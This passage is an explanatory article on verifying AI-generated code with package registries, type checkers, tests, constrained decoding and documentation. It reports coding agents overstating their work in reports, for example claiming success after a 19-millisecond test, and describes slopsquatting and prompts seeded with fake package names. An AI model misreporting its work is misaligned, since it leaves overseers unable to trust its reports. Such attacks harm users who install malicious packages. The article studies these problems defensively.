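# Checking AI-written code against package registries, documentation, type checkers and tests

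## What a coding assistant claims and which tools can check it

A coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write and change software in response to requests in ordinary language. Some assistants complete lines inside an editor. Others, called coding agents, work alone for minutes or hours, reading files, editing them and running commands. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code among the commercial products. Coding assistants produce code and make claims about it, such as that a package exists, that a function takes a certain argument, or that the program runs.

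Any such statement is a code claim, whether the assistant makes it outright or only implies it by writing a line of code. Unlike most statements by language models, code claims can often be tested with ordinary software tools. Programmers built most of these tools to catch their own mistakes, long before language models wrote any code. In what follows, a checker is any tool that returns a verdict on a code claim. How useful a verdict is depends on exactly what the tool tests, which is often narrower than what the user wants to know.

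### One reply and the claims inside it

Suppose a user asks for Python code that extracts the tables from a twelve-page PDF, and the assistant answers with an installation command and three lines of code:

```
pip install camelot

import camelot
tables = camelot.read_pdf("report.pdf", merge_pages=True)
tables.export("tables.csv", f="csv")
```

The assistant adds that the code works, that Camelot is well maintained, and that it has tested the code. The reply is made up for illustration, but Camelot is a real library and `read_pdf` is its main function. The reply contains three mistakes, and each gets past at least one reasonable check.

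A package, or library, is ready-made code that other programs can use. A package registry is a public index from which anyone can install packages by name, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install` fetches a package from PyPI. A function is a named piece of code, and its arguments are the values a program passes to it, here a file name and a setting called `merge_pages`. A library's API is the set of functions and arguments it offers to other programs, and its documentation describes them for human readers. A type checker reads code without running it and checks that values and functions are combined in permitted ways. For example, it reports an error if the code adds a number to a piece of text. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running code that might do damage.

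| Claim in the reply | Checker | Cost | Question it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `camelot` is a package one can install | Registry lookup | Under a second; a connection to PyPI or a copy of its list | Does an entry with this name exist? | Whether it is the PDF library, and whether it is safe |
| `read_pdf` exists and takes `merge_pages` | Documentation, or the function's definition in the installed library | Seconds; the right version of the right library | Does the definition allow this argument? | Whether the argument has any effect |
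| The values are of the right kind | Type checker, such as Mypy or Pyright | Seconds; the library plus descriptions of its types | Do the declared types permit this combination? | Wrong values of the right type; anything the library leaves undeclared |
| The code works | Tests in a sandbox | Seconds to hours; installed software, sample files, known answers | Does the code give the expected output on these inputs? | Every other input, and whether the expected output was right |
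| "I tested it" | The log of commands the assistant ran | Seconds to minutes; a complete log | Did a test run on this version, and did it pass? | Whether the test was any good |
| The library is well maintained | Release history, then a person | Seconds for the dates, longer for the judgement | When did the last release appear? | Whether the upkeep is good, and whether it will last |
| This is the right library for the job (implied) | A trial on the user's own files, then a person | Hours or more | Do the results serve on this sample? | Needs that the sample does not contain |

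### Names, arguments and types

A registry lookup takes the least effort of the checks in the table, and its result is the easiest to read too much into. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) used it to measure how often models refer to packages that do not exist, an error known as package hallucination. They compared the package names that the models produced with a master list from the registry and counted any name missing from the list as invented.

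The name `camelot` is on the list, but it belongs to the wrong package. PyPI's *Camelot* page describes a framework for building desktop business applications, with no connection to PDFs. The PDF library installs as `camelot-py`, but code imports it as `camelot`, so the line `import camelot` is correct for the right package and doesn't reveal that the install command above it was wrong. The confusion is common enough that Camelot's *Frequently Asked Questions* has an entry for people who installed the wrong package. The same problem affects another PDF table extractor, tabula-py, whose *FAQ* tells users who installed `tabula` to remove it and install `tabula-py`.

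The lookup correctly found that an entry called `camelot` exists. The mistake is to take this as proof that the command installs the PDF library. A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes something wrong, and a false rejection when it fails something right. Whether a verdict is either of these depends on the claim one meant to check, so it helps to state that claim narrowly. A PyPI listing implies little about a package, as PyPI describes itself as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". An attacker can register a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent, a practice called slopsquatting, and the lookup will then pass that name too.

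Suppose the user has installed `camelot-py`, and the assistant then claims that `read_pdf` takes an argument called `merge_pages`. Camelot's *API Reference* gives the function's signature, which lists the arguments it accepts and their default values, and `merge_pages` is not there. A person who reads the entry will see that the argument is invented. An automatic comparison with the signature may not catch it, because the signature ends in `**kwargs`, Python's notation for "and any further named arguments". Running the code may not catch it either. In Camelot's source code, `read_pdf` checks its extra arguments against the chosen parsing method and passes them to a parser, and the default parser accepts unknown arguments but ignores them. The code may well run without an error message while `merge_pages` has no effect, and the user will believe that tables that span several pages have been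 joined.

Some names take more work to check than others. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a tool for checking updates to code that relies on outdated APIs. The tool needs only a lookup to check a class or a constant, because the name stands alone. To check a method, which is a function that belongs to a particular kind of object, the tool must first work out what the object is. In the sample reply, a checker has to establish that `tables` holds a Camelot `TableList` before it can check whether a `TableList` has a method called `export`.

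Type checkers do this sort of tracing across a whole program. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested static analysis tools, which check code without running it, on Python that six models wrote for three sets of programming problems requiring libraries. The tools caught between 16% and 70% of all errors, and between 14% and 85% of the errors that involved nonexistent packages, functions or arguments, or values of the wrong type. The researchers reviewed 600 such errors by hand and judged that static analysis could plausibly catch 48.5% to 77% of them, depending on the problem set.

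The models in that experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 3 among them, are old, and newer ones will make a different mix of mistakes. But some of the reasons for the ceiling have little to do with the model. Python lets the type of a value change as the program runs. For example, averaging one column of a data table gives a different type of result from averaging two. Library authors also leave types out or declare them loosely. Camelot's `flavor` argument, which selects the parsing method, takes text. If an assistant writes `flavor="grid"`, a type checker accepts it because "grid" is text. Camelot stops with an error only when the code runs, because it has no method with that name.

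Type checkers also reject correct programs, sometimes many of them. On one of the three problem sets, Pyright flagged 82% of GPT-4's faulty programs, but only 43% of the programs it flagged were faulty.

### Running the code

Running the code for a few seconds catches the wrong package, which the registry lookup missed. With the business framework installed, Python stops at the second line with an error that `camelot` has no `read_pdf`. Running code takes more preparation than a lookup, though, because somebody has to provide the right version of Python, the libraries, a sample file and a place where a stranger's package can do no harm. For larger pieces of software, this preparation is a project in itself. For *FeatureArc*, a benchmark for coding agents, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an offline container for every task, a sealed software environment with all the necessary libraries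 installed, and gave each agent up to four hours per request.

With the right package installed, the code runs to the end and writes a file, but the claim that "it works" is still false. `read_pdf` reads only page 1 by default, and the sample reply doesn't change that setting, so the user gets the tables from the first page and no warning that the other eleven pages were skipped. A test would catch this if it used a twelve-page PDF with a known number of tables, but a test on a one-page PDF would pass. The library's own quality score wouldn't help either. Camelot's home page shows an accuracy of 99.02 for a sample table, but that score rates only a table the library found and can't reveal tables on pages it never opened. Real test suites are often too weak to tell correct code from nearly correct code.

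### Claims about testing, upkeep and fitness

The claim "I tested it" can be checked against the log of what the assistant ran. If the assistant runs in a chat window and cannot execute code, the claim is false. For an agent that does run commands, checking the claim requires rules for what counts as running tests, passing them and claiming success. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts tests as run if the agent called a standard test program such as pytest, or a script of checks that changes no file in the project. It counts them as passed if the summary shows passes and no failures, or if the script ended cleanly. For a claim of success, one of the agent's last three messages must state success and the final message must contain no hedge. Although this last rule only has to recognise a confident sentence, it needed one revision, after which it held up on 18 of 20 further requests.

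Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs behind them. In 37.24% of the reports, they found at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 faulty claims, most overstated what the work had achieved. One agent had tested a plugin for 19 milliseconds against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should now start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Only 13 of the 339 claims misreported what the agent had done. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found similar evidence in small staged tasks, where most of the fourteen set-ups never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut.

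A log check that only confirms that some test ran will miss most problems. It also has to establish which version of the code ran and under what conditions. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build other agents, four of the six unsupported reports on newly built systems were about code that had never run in its final form.

Matching a sentence to the right piece of evidence takes more than a simple tool. Yang and colleagues' detector uses GPT-6 Astra, a large language model. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one of its false alarms, it rejected a supported statement that an installation command had created a certain file. The log showed that the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file, but the detector rejected the statement because no later step confirmed it.

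The claim that a package is "well maintained" is even harder to check. A script can read version numbers and dates from a registry, but a judgement based on them goes out of date. For example, the pypdf_table_extraction project describes itself as the continuation of Camelot and offers a compatible replacement. A reader of the project's page could at one time have reasonably concluded that Camelot was no longer maintained, but Camelot has since released version 2.0.0.

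The assistant also implies, without stating it, that the library suits the user's documents. If the PDFs are scans, Camelot's home page rules them out, while PyPI's page for the same release of `camelot-py` gives an installation command for handling them. If the tables are mostly blank, like a sign-up sheet, the default parser may drop them, because Camelot discards any ruled grid that is at least 90% empty as probable noise. That rule works well for annual reports but badly for sign-up sheets, and no tool can determine which the user intends to process.

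### What a pass is worth

How far to trust a pass depends on both the checker's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of claims that were wrong before anyone checked.

Take a checker that catches 80% of wrong replies and mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones, and give it 1,000 replies of which 100 are wrong. It passes 20 of the wrong replies and 855 of the right ones, so about 2.3% of what passes is wrong. Now give the same checker 1,000 replies of which 500 are wrong. It passes 100 wrong replies and 475 right ones, and 17.4% of what passes is wrong. The tool has not changed, but a pass leaves more than seven times as much doubt. In general, if *b* is the base rate of errors, *a* the share of wrong claims that the checker accepts and *r* the share of right claims that it rejects, then

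share of passes that are wrong = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)).

As assistants improve, an unchanged checker's passes become more trustworthy and its rejections less so. When 500 replies in 1,000 are wrong, about 6% of its rejections are false alarms. When only 100 are wrong, it rejects 80 of them along with 45 good replies, so 36% of its rejections are false alarms.

*FeatureArc* tested ten agents that extended software features in successive stages, each building on its own earlier code. Tests hidden from the agents checked every stage, and the agents also ran tests of their own. Among stages that ended with a passing self-test, 28.7% were wrong when the previous stage had succeeded, and 75.5% were wrong when it had failed.

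The agents' self-tests carried almost no information, whether the previous stage had succeeded or failed. Wang and colleagues also report how often the next stage succeeded regardless of the self-test, which implies that 29.8% of stages were wrong after a success and 77.4% after a failure. Knowing that the agent's own test had passed changed these probabilities by only one or two percentage points, so the base rates, rather than worse tests after a failure, seem to explain the difference in the numbers above. One likely reason the self-tests were so uninformative is that the same agent writes the code and the test, so a misreading of the request can end up in both.

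### Overseeing work that nobody reads in full

A user with twelve pages of tables can compare the output with the PDF, but this stops being possible as the work grows. In 37% of the 13,000 real programming sessions in a collection cited by Wang and colleagues, agents wrote virtually all the code that the developers kept. Developers increasingly hand over a task, come back later and, as Yang and colleagues describe, read the agent's report instead of following its steps. They have to judge work that they cannot inspect in full. This is the oversight problem, and it grows as AI systems become more capable, because a supervisor may lack the skill as well as the time to follow the work. Automated oversight is the attempt to get help from tools or other models.

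Code is a convenient small case for studying how tools can check an AI's claims. The checks take little effort, and anyone can repeat them. Researchers can also measure the checkers' own errors by running hidden tests or reading the log afterwards and counting the mistakes the checkers missed. A single short reply can contain both a claim that a lookup settles in under a second and a claim that no tool can settle, which makes the method's limits easy to see. But code is also a favourable case, so success with package names is weak evidence about anything harder.

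There are four main views on how to use the checkers. The first is that software around the model should run the lookups, type checks and tests, and block any reply that fails. The second is to give the model documentation, such as the real signature of `read_pdf`, before it writes any code. The third is to retrain the model on the checkers' results so that it stops inventing arguments like `merge_pages`. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and in it an automatic checker decides the rewards instead of a person or another model. The fourth is to teach the model to do its own checking, so that it looks up the package before it answers and states what it has not verified.

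A developer could combine all four, but each relies on the checkers' verdicts, and how far those verdicts can be trusted depends on three questions. The first is whether a package that exists is the right one and safe to install. If it isn't, a gate built on registry lookups will still accept it, as it would `pip install camelot`. The second is whether passing the tests means that the code is correct. If it doesn't, retraining is especially vulnerable, because every false acceptance rewards a mistake. The third is whether any of these tools can check a claim like "well maintained", which so far only a person can judge, using some dates and their own opinion.

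## Enforcing checks from outside the model

A language model picks each piece of its output by probability, so no amount of training or instruction reduces the chance of an invented package name to exactly zero. A few lines of ordinary software can block every name missing from the registry by checking each one against the registry's list before anything runs. The check doesn't require anyone to understand the model, retrain it or trust its reports. It will also work on later models, and it works just as well when a hostile prompt has manipulated the model.

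Hostile prompts do have a large effect on models that run without such a check. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend packages. When they planted made-up package names in the requests, the share of invented names in the replies rose by up to 45 percentage points, and reached 80.9% to 95.2% for Ruby. A lookup checks a planted name the same way as any other.

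Asking the model to check its own work is a poor substitute for an outside check. In the same study, having the model criticise and revise its answer up to five times (self-refinement) lowered the average share of invented names only from 29.7% to 25.6%. For one model writing Python, it raised the share from 12.6% to 26.4%. The likely reason, given in *Names Can Hurt* (2026), is that a model double-checking a name can repeat the mistake that produced it.

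### A lookup between the reply and the installation

The simplest outside check runs after the model has finished writing. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A program collects the names that the code imports, drops those that come with Python, looks up the rest on PyPI and flags every name that is not found. A "not found" result is conclusive because nobody can install a package under that name.

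The lookup has to happen before installation, since installing a Python package can run code from that package. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a hook that does this, a small program that intercepts each command a coding agent sends to the computer. The hook lets most commands through unchanged, but when it intercepts `pip install`, it looks up the package names on PyPI and returns either "allow" or "block". It uses the same data as existing audit tools, so its only advantage is that it acts earlier.

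If the hook blocks a command, it sends its reasons to the agent, which can correct the command or put the problem to the user. The hook never rewrites a command itself. Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeat an invented package name when they get the same request again, so retrying without the reasons may fail the same way. If the agent knows which name is missing, it can search the registry for another. If every attempt fails, the user gets an error message and no package, which is annoying but harmless.

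Most lookup errors are rejections of valid names. Python's `os`, `math` and `json` modules come with the language and aren't listed on PyPI, so a check that compares import lines only with the registry will flag them as invented. Djire and colleagues found that 32.3% of the names the models recommended for Python were flagged as invented without a list of standard modules, and 24.7% with one, so almost a quarter of the rejections had been false. After self-refinement, a third of the rejections were false. A check on install commands needs the list less, because `pip install os` is a mistake anyway.

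Import names also cause false rejections. Code that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, so a lookup has to convert the import name to the package name before checking the registry. Hillah and colleagues keep a table of such pairs. They gave 189 realistic programming tasks to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found almost no invented packages after applying the table. Because of the base-rate effect, nearly every rejection from a lookup without the table would be a false alarm on tasks like these.

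So on ordinary requests the gate now guards against a rare event, but a quick lookup is still worthwhile because a single malicious package can do a lot of harm.

Sometimes a registry lookup gets no response. A check that allows unverified names will eventually accept an invented one, while a check that blocks them prevents all installation whenever the connection drops. Hillah and colleagues assign such a name a 50% probability of being invented and leave the decision to whoever sets the policy. No policy setting protects against slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers an invented name so that the registry lists it as a real package.

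### Blocking a wrong name while the model writes

A lookup after the fact throws away the reply it rejects. Constrained decoding steps in earlier, by blocking, while the model writes, every next token that would break a stated rule. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and a model writes by adding one token after another. With a constraint in place, each addition takes four steps:

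1. The model reads the request and the text so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The checker works out which tokens could still lead to something the rule permits.
3. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one.
4. The decoder draws a token from those that remain, adds it to the text and starts again.

In symbols, let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, and let *A* be the set of permitted tokens. The new probability of a permitted token is

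*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of *p*(*u*) over all tokens *u* in *A*,

and the new probability of every other token is zero. *Z* is the share of the model's own probability that the rule leaves standing. When *Z* is close to 1, the constraint changes almost nothing. When *Z* is close to 0, the model has to continue with a token that it would hardly ever have produced.

In a small example, a registry has only four packages (`camelot`, `camelot-py`, `tabula-py` and `pypdf`), and a model's vocabulary has eight tokens: `cam`, `elot`, `tab`, `ula`, `py`, `pdf`, `-` and a line break that ends the name. The model has just written `pip install` and a space.

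| Name so far | Allowed next | Blocked next |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `cam`, `tab`, `py` | `elot`, `ula`, `pdf`, `-`, line break |
| `cam` | `elot` | the other seven |
| `camelot` | `-`, line break | `cam`, `elot`, `tab`, `ula`, `py`, `pdf` |
| `camelot-` | `py` | the other seven, including `pdf` and the line break |
| `camelot-py` | line break | the other seven |

Suppose that after `camelot-` the model gives `pdf` a probability of 0.7 and `py` a probability of 0.2, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other tokens. Without the constraint, it would probably write `camelot-pdf`, which is not on the list. The constraint blocks every token except `py`, so *Z* is 0.2 and the probability of `py` rises to 1. The model then writes `pip install camelot-py`, which installs the PDF library.

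That was partly luck. One token earlier, the constraint also permitted a line break because `camelot` is on the list. If the model had stopped there, the constraint would have let the wrong package through. If the model had instead started another invented name with `pdf`, the constraint would have blocked that token and shifted the probability to `cam`, `tab` and `py`. Each of these leads to a real package, but not necessarily the one the user needs.

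### PackMonitor and its zero

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) implements this for all of PyPI. Liu and colleagues observe that the registry publishes a complete, finite list of valid package names, whereas most factual statements can't be checked against a complete list of true ones, so a checker can only look for evidence. Whether a package name is valid is therefore decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure always ends with the correct yes or no. They conclude that it is possible to prevent invented package names outright, while other methods only make them less common.

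If the constraint applied everywhere, the model could write only package names. PackMonitor therefore runs a parser on the output as it is generated, to separate prose from code blocks and find lines of code that begin with `pip install`. The constraint turns on after those words, covers each package name on the line, and turns off at the line break.

To find the permitted tokens quickly, PackMonitor turns the list into a finite automaton, a network of states in which each character leads to at most one next state. The left-hand column of the table above shows five states of a very small automaton; the real one covers 706,618 names. The automaton moves one character at a time, but the model's tokens can be several characters long, so PackMonitor also arranges the model's vocabulary as a tree of characters and follows the two structures together. A token is permitted if the automaton can follow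 all its characters from its current state. Building an automaton for about 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, too long to repeat for every request, so PackMonitor builds it once and loads the saved copy in less than a tenth of a second.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model through 1,000 rounds of HFuzzer, a program that writes requests likely to make models invent package names. Between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages that the models recommended did not exist, and PackMonitor reduced that share to zero for all five.

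Methods that shift token probabilities without forbidding any tokens don't achieve this. Djire and colleagues tried several, including DoLa, which compares a model's early and late layers and favours tokens whose probability rises between them. On average, 38.0% of names were invented with DoLa, more than the 29.7% from the unmodified models, largely because it failed badly on two of the eight models.

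Djire and colleagues also point out that a method can score well by recommending fewer packages. PackMonitor did not get to zero that way, since the number of recommendations fell by only 2% to 11% on four of the models and rose by half on the fifth, CodeLlama. Liu and colleagues report that PackMonitor adds 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response, although their measurements for CodeLlama show an increase of 0.58 seconds. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, did not change. This is expected because the constraint is off unless an install command appears, so the result is weak evidence about any harm the constraint might do while it is on.

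Unless the software had a bug, the result had to be zero, because the constraint permitted only names on the list and the test counted a name as invented if it was missing from that list. Hillah and colleagues make the same point about their own lookup, which must match the correct answers because both come from the registry. The experiment shows that the engineering works and that it is fast. The guarantee comes from the argument about decidability and depends on the quality of the list. If the list is a month old, PackMonitor blocks every package that appeared during that month. A company that uses private packages has to add their names to the list.

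The guarantee also covers only install commands. Liu and colleagues tested chat replies. They left to future work the other places where programmers name packages, such as a project's `requirements.txt` file, and agents that work through a whole task. PackMonitor treats an `import` line as ordinary code, so an assistant using it could still write a correct install command and import an invented module on the next line.

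### From names to types

Nobody can list all valid programs the way PyPI lists its packages, but a compiler can check whether a finished program breaks the rules of its language. Constrained decoding has to determine whether an unfinished program could still become valid, which is harder. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it reports almost any half-written program as an error.

An early method dealt with one small part of the problem: what may follow an object's name and a dot. Programming editors already list the valid options at that point. Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, fetched the same list whenever a model wrote such a dot in Java code, and blocked all other continuations. With six attempts per task, the method raised the compilation rate of SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, from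 60.0% to 73.0%. OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003 reached 62.7% without it.

Agreement with the code the projects' developers wrote improved far less, since the constraint gave the small model no information about what the code was for. On a measure of how many names matched in sequence, SantaCoder rose from 38.1% to 40.7%, compared with 45.0% for the larger model.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extended the method to a large part of the type system of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare the types of values. Type errors caused 94% of the compilation failures in the code their models wrote and syntax errors caused 6%, so constraining syntax alone could have prevented few of them.

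In one example from the paper, a program has to test whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model CodeLlama has already converted the text to a number, stored it as `num`, and just written `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` expects text, so the argument must not end there. Without a constraint, the model continued with `, 10)`, and the program did not compile.

The constrained version tracks that `num` is a number and that the argument must be text. It then searches for chains of operations that lead from a number to text. It finds `.toString()`, so it permits the dot and blocks the comma. CodeLlama then wrote `num.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

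When Mündler and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary this way, no program was finished within five minutes. Their decoder therefore draws one token, tests it and draws again only if it fails, which gives the same result as blocking all the bad tokens in advance. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. The median time per program still rose by 39% on HumanEval and by 52% on MBPP, a similar set of problems.

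Across six open models, compilation errors fell by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Eliminating every syntax error would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8% of compilation errors, respectively. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% of its previous value. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

Some compilation errors remained because the model never finished the program. In one case, the constraint stopped CodeLlama from using `.sort` on a number. The model used `.toString` instead and kept adding operations to the same line until it reached the length limit.

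Because of how Mündler and colleagues set up the comparison behind these figures, the constraint could not lower the correctness scores. Their checker has about 11,000 lines of code, against more than 427,000 in the TypeScript compiler, and doesn't cover the whole language. To estimate what a complete checker would achieve, they first let each model write without the constraint and kept every program that compiled. They generated a new program under the constraint only when the first one failed to compile. A program that doesn't compile fails its tests anyway, so replacing it could not make the score worse.

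### When the rule leaves out valid code

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) used the same checker and the same six models to generate about 104,000 programs, half with the constraint applied from the start and half without it. They ran the models at three settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.

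The models passed significantly more tests without the constraint in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, problem set and temperature, and the other two showed no significant difference. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

The constraint was meant to make programs compile, but the share of Qwen's programs that compiled fell from 98.1% without it to 90.9% with it. Programs that did not compile account for about seven of the ten points that Qwen lost. Some of these were incomplete because they had hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. The other three points or so come from programs that compiled but gave wrong answers.

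The damage comes when the checker rejects valid code. One HumanEval problem asks how many even and how many odd palindromes there are up to a given number. A natural solution calls a function named `isPalindrome` in the main part of the program and defines it further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker doesn't, because the function has not been defined when it is called. So once the model has written `is`, the checker blocks `Palindrome` and allows only functions that already exist. The model instead writes `isNaN`, a built-in test for values that are not numbers, and later defines an unused helper called `isN`. The resulting program compiles but doesn't count palindromes. Other times, the model repeats itself until it reaches the limit.

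*Z* in the formula above is tiny at this point because the constraint removed `Palindrome`, which held nearly all the model's probability. The model must then continue from text unlike the code it learned from, where its predictions are poor.

Biagiola and colleagues measured this with the negative log-likelihood, which for a program of *n* tokens is

−(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(*tᵢ* | all earlier tokens) for *i* = 1 to *n*.

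A high value means that the program consists of tokens the model considered unlikely. At the lowest temperature, the constraint significantly raised the value on an average of 22.5% of the problems across the models, and the programs that ran out of time had the most extreme values. For the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, the difference disappeared when the comparison included only problems it solved both with and without the constraint, as one would expect if the constraint does harm only where it forces the model away from its usual output.

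The checker also rejected 982 of 4,231 finished programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints and the real compiler had accepted, a false rejection rate of 23%. When a checker wrongly rejects a finished program, someone sees the rejection and can try again or overrule it, but a false rejection while the model is partway through a line changes the program without leaving a trace.

One remedy is to train the model to write code that the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded two models for passing the checker. This raised Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. For Gemma-2-2B, the two scores became nearly equal at around 32%, but mainly because its unconstrained score had fallen from 35.7%. The reward for correct types had favoured well-typed but incorrect programs.

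A better remedy is to complete the rule, where possible. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a simple configuration file format whose grammar is small enough to write down in full. They gave three models 100 tasks, ten times each, and counted how often the output exactly matched the reference solution. They then repeated the test with a grammar that was complete except that it forbade a space before the equals sign, so `name="x"` was allowed and `name = "x"` was not.

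| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model most, since about 40% of its unconstrained files had contained errors. It did not help the strongest model, which hardly ever made a syntax mistake. The missing space then made the strongest model fail on almost every attempt, mostly by running out of time. So as models improve, a constraint of this kind helps less, but a gap in it can still do as much harm.

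The harm depends on how much probability the model places on what the rule leaves out, so the size of the gap is a poor predictor. Forbidding all comments, or a whole style of writing names, did not harm any of the three models, probably because they rarely needed either feature for these tasks, whereas they put a space before the equals sign on nearly every line of TOML.

A rule that lets some errors through is much less dangerous than one that refuses valid code. Even the complete TOML grammar allows a file to define the same name twice, a mistake that accounted for 66 of the 102 errors that remained for Qwen-2.5-32B. But the model would have made those mistakes without the grammar too, so missing them did no harm. Biagiola and colleagues nevertheless advise designers to make a rule sound first, so that it accepts nothing invalid, and to widen it afterwards, because only a sound rule guarantees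 correct output. Their results suggest the opposite order for anyone who cares more about working programs than about the guarantee. The TOML grammar that accepted some invalid files helped or had no effect, while rules that refused valid code caused most of the harm.

### Which rules to enforce, and where

The studies by Mündler and colleagues and by Biagiola and colleagues tested different uses of the same tool, which explains why their results appear to conflict. A partial type checker helps when it is used to repair programs that have already failed, but does harm when it constrains programs that would have been fine without it. The procedure that Mündler and colleagues adopted to estimate the effect of a complete checker is therefore a sensible way to use an incomplete one. The model first writes without the constraint, and the real compiler checks the result. The model then rewrites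 only the programs that failed, this time with the constraint.

A rule is safe to enforce while the model writes if it allows nearly all the valid output the model is likely to produce. A list of package names meets this condition for install commands if it is up to date and includes any private packages. A complete grammar for a data format also meets it. The type rules of a full programming language do not yet meet it with existing checkers.

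Rules about how to call a library's functions are even less ready to be enforced during generation. Miranda-Pena and colleagues generated such rules automatically from the documentation inside Python libraries. Only 19% to 61% of the programs that broke the rules contained an error of any kind, depending on the model and the problem set, and the rules caught 4% to 22% of all faulty programs. Enforcing them token by token would block a lot of working code, but they may still be useful as warnings after the code is written.

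Anyone considering a new rule can test it in advance by letting the model write programs without it, keeping the ones that work, and counting how many of those the rule would have rejected. Biagiola and colleagues did this with their 4,231 programs. If the rule would have rejected more than a handful of working programs, it should be applied after the model has written the code, when a person or an agent can see the rejection and respond to it.

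Most users of commercial assistants can't use constrained decoding, because it needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token. In 2025, according to Mündler and colleagues, commercial services returned only the tokens the model had picked. The companies that run the models can build in constraints themselves, and some have done so for output in JSON, a common data format. Users who want to enforce their own rules on such a model have to check the finished reply before a computer acts on it.

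## Giving the model current documentation before it writes

A check can reject an invented argument without supplying the right one. If the prompt had included the signature of Camelot's `read_pdf`, a model would have had the real list of arguments, which doesn't include `merge_pages`. It would also have had the default setting, which reads only the first page. Overlooking that default is a mistake that no lookup or type checker catches. On this view, a lot of bad code comes from the model lacking a documented fact or having an outdated version of it, so the remedy is to find the right page and put it in the prompt before the model starts.

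Researchers call these errors API hallucinations. The term covers calls to functions that don't exist, calls that pass the wrong arguments to a real function, and calls to real functions that don't do what the task needs.

### Why libraries defeat memory

How well a model calls a function depends heavily on how often the function appeared in its training data. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* using CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 short Python tasks that each need one call to a cloud service such as Amazon's or Microsoft's. The prompt contains the imports, the variables and a comment describing what the call should do, and it stops just before the call. The researchers scored each answer by checking whether the call fitted an empty function with the same required and optional arguments as the real one.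 A call with a wrong value in the right argument still passes, so the scores overstate how many calls would work.

They then counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, one of the largest public collections of code for training models. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, wrote valid calls for 93.66% of the functions that appeared more than 100 times, 78.67% of those that appeared 11 to 100 times, and 38.58% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. It was otherwise a capable programmer, solving 90.2% of the HumanEval programming problems.

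Public training data doesn't contain the functions inside a company's own software at all. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had four open models fill in a missing call in each of 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project. The models hallucinated 12.75% of the calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of the calls to the project's own functions. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

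Libraries also change. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) followed the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through 29 versions. Depending on the library, 33% to 71% of the tracked functions appeared, disappeared or changed their arguments. Training mixes code for all these versions and gives the model no explicit way to tell them apart. Many projects deliberately stay on an old version, so always assuming the newest one wouldn't solve the problem.

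Rewriting a library can make all of a model's training examples for it out of date. The maintainer of gRPCClient.jl, a Julia package, rewrote it for version 1.0.0 and then realised that no model could have learned from examples of the new version. In response, the maintainer combined all the package's documentation into one file for models to read, as the forum post *Improving the experience of working with Julia packages with llms.txt* describes.

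### How a page gets into the prompt

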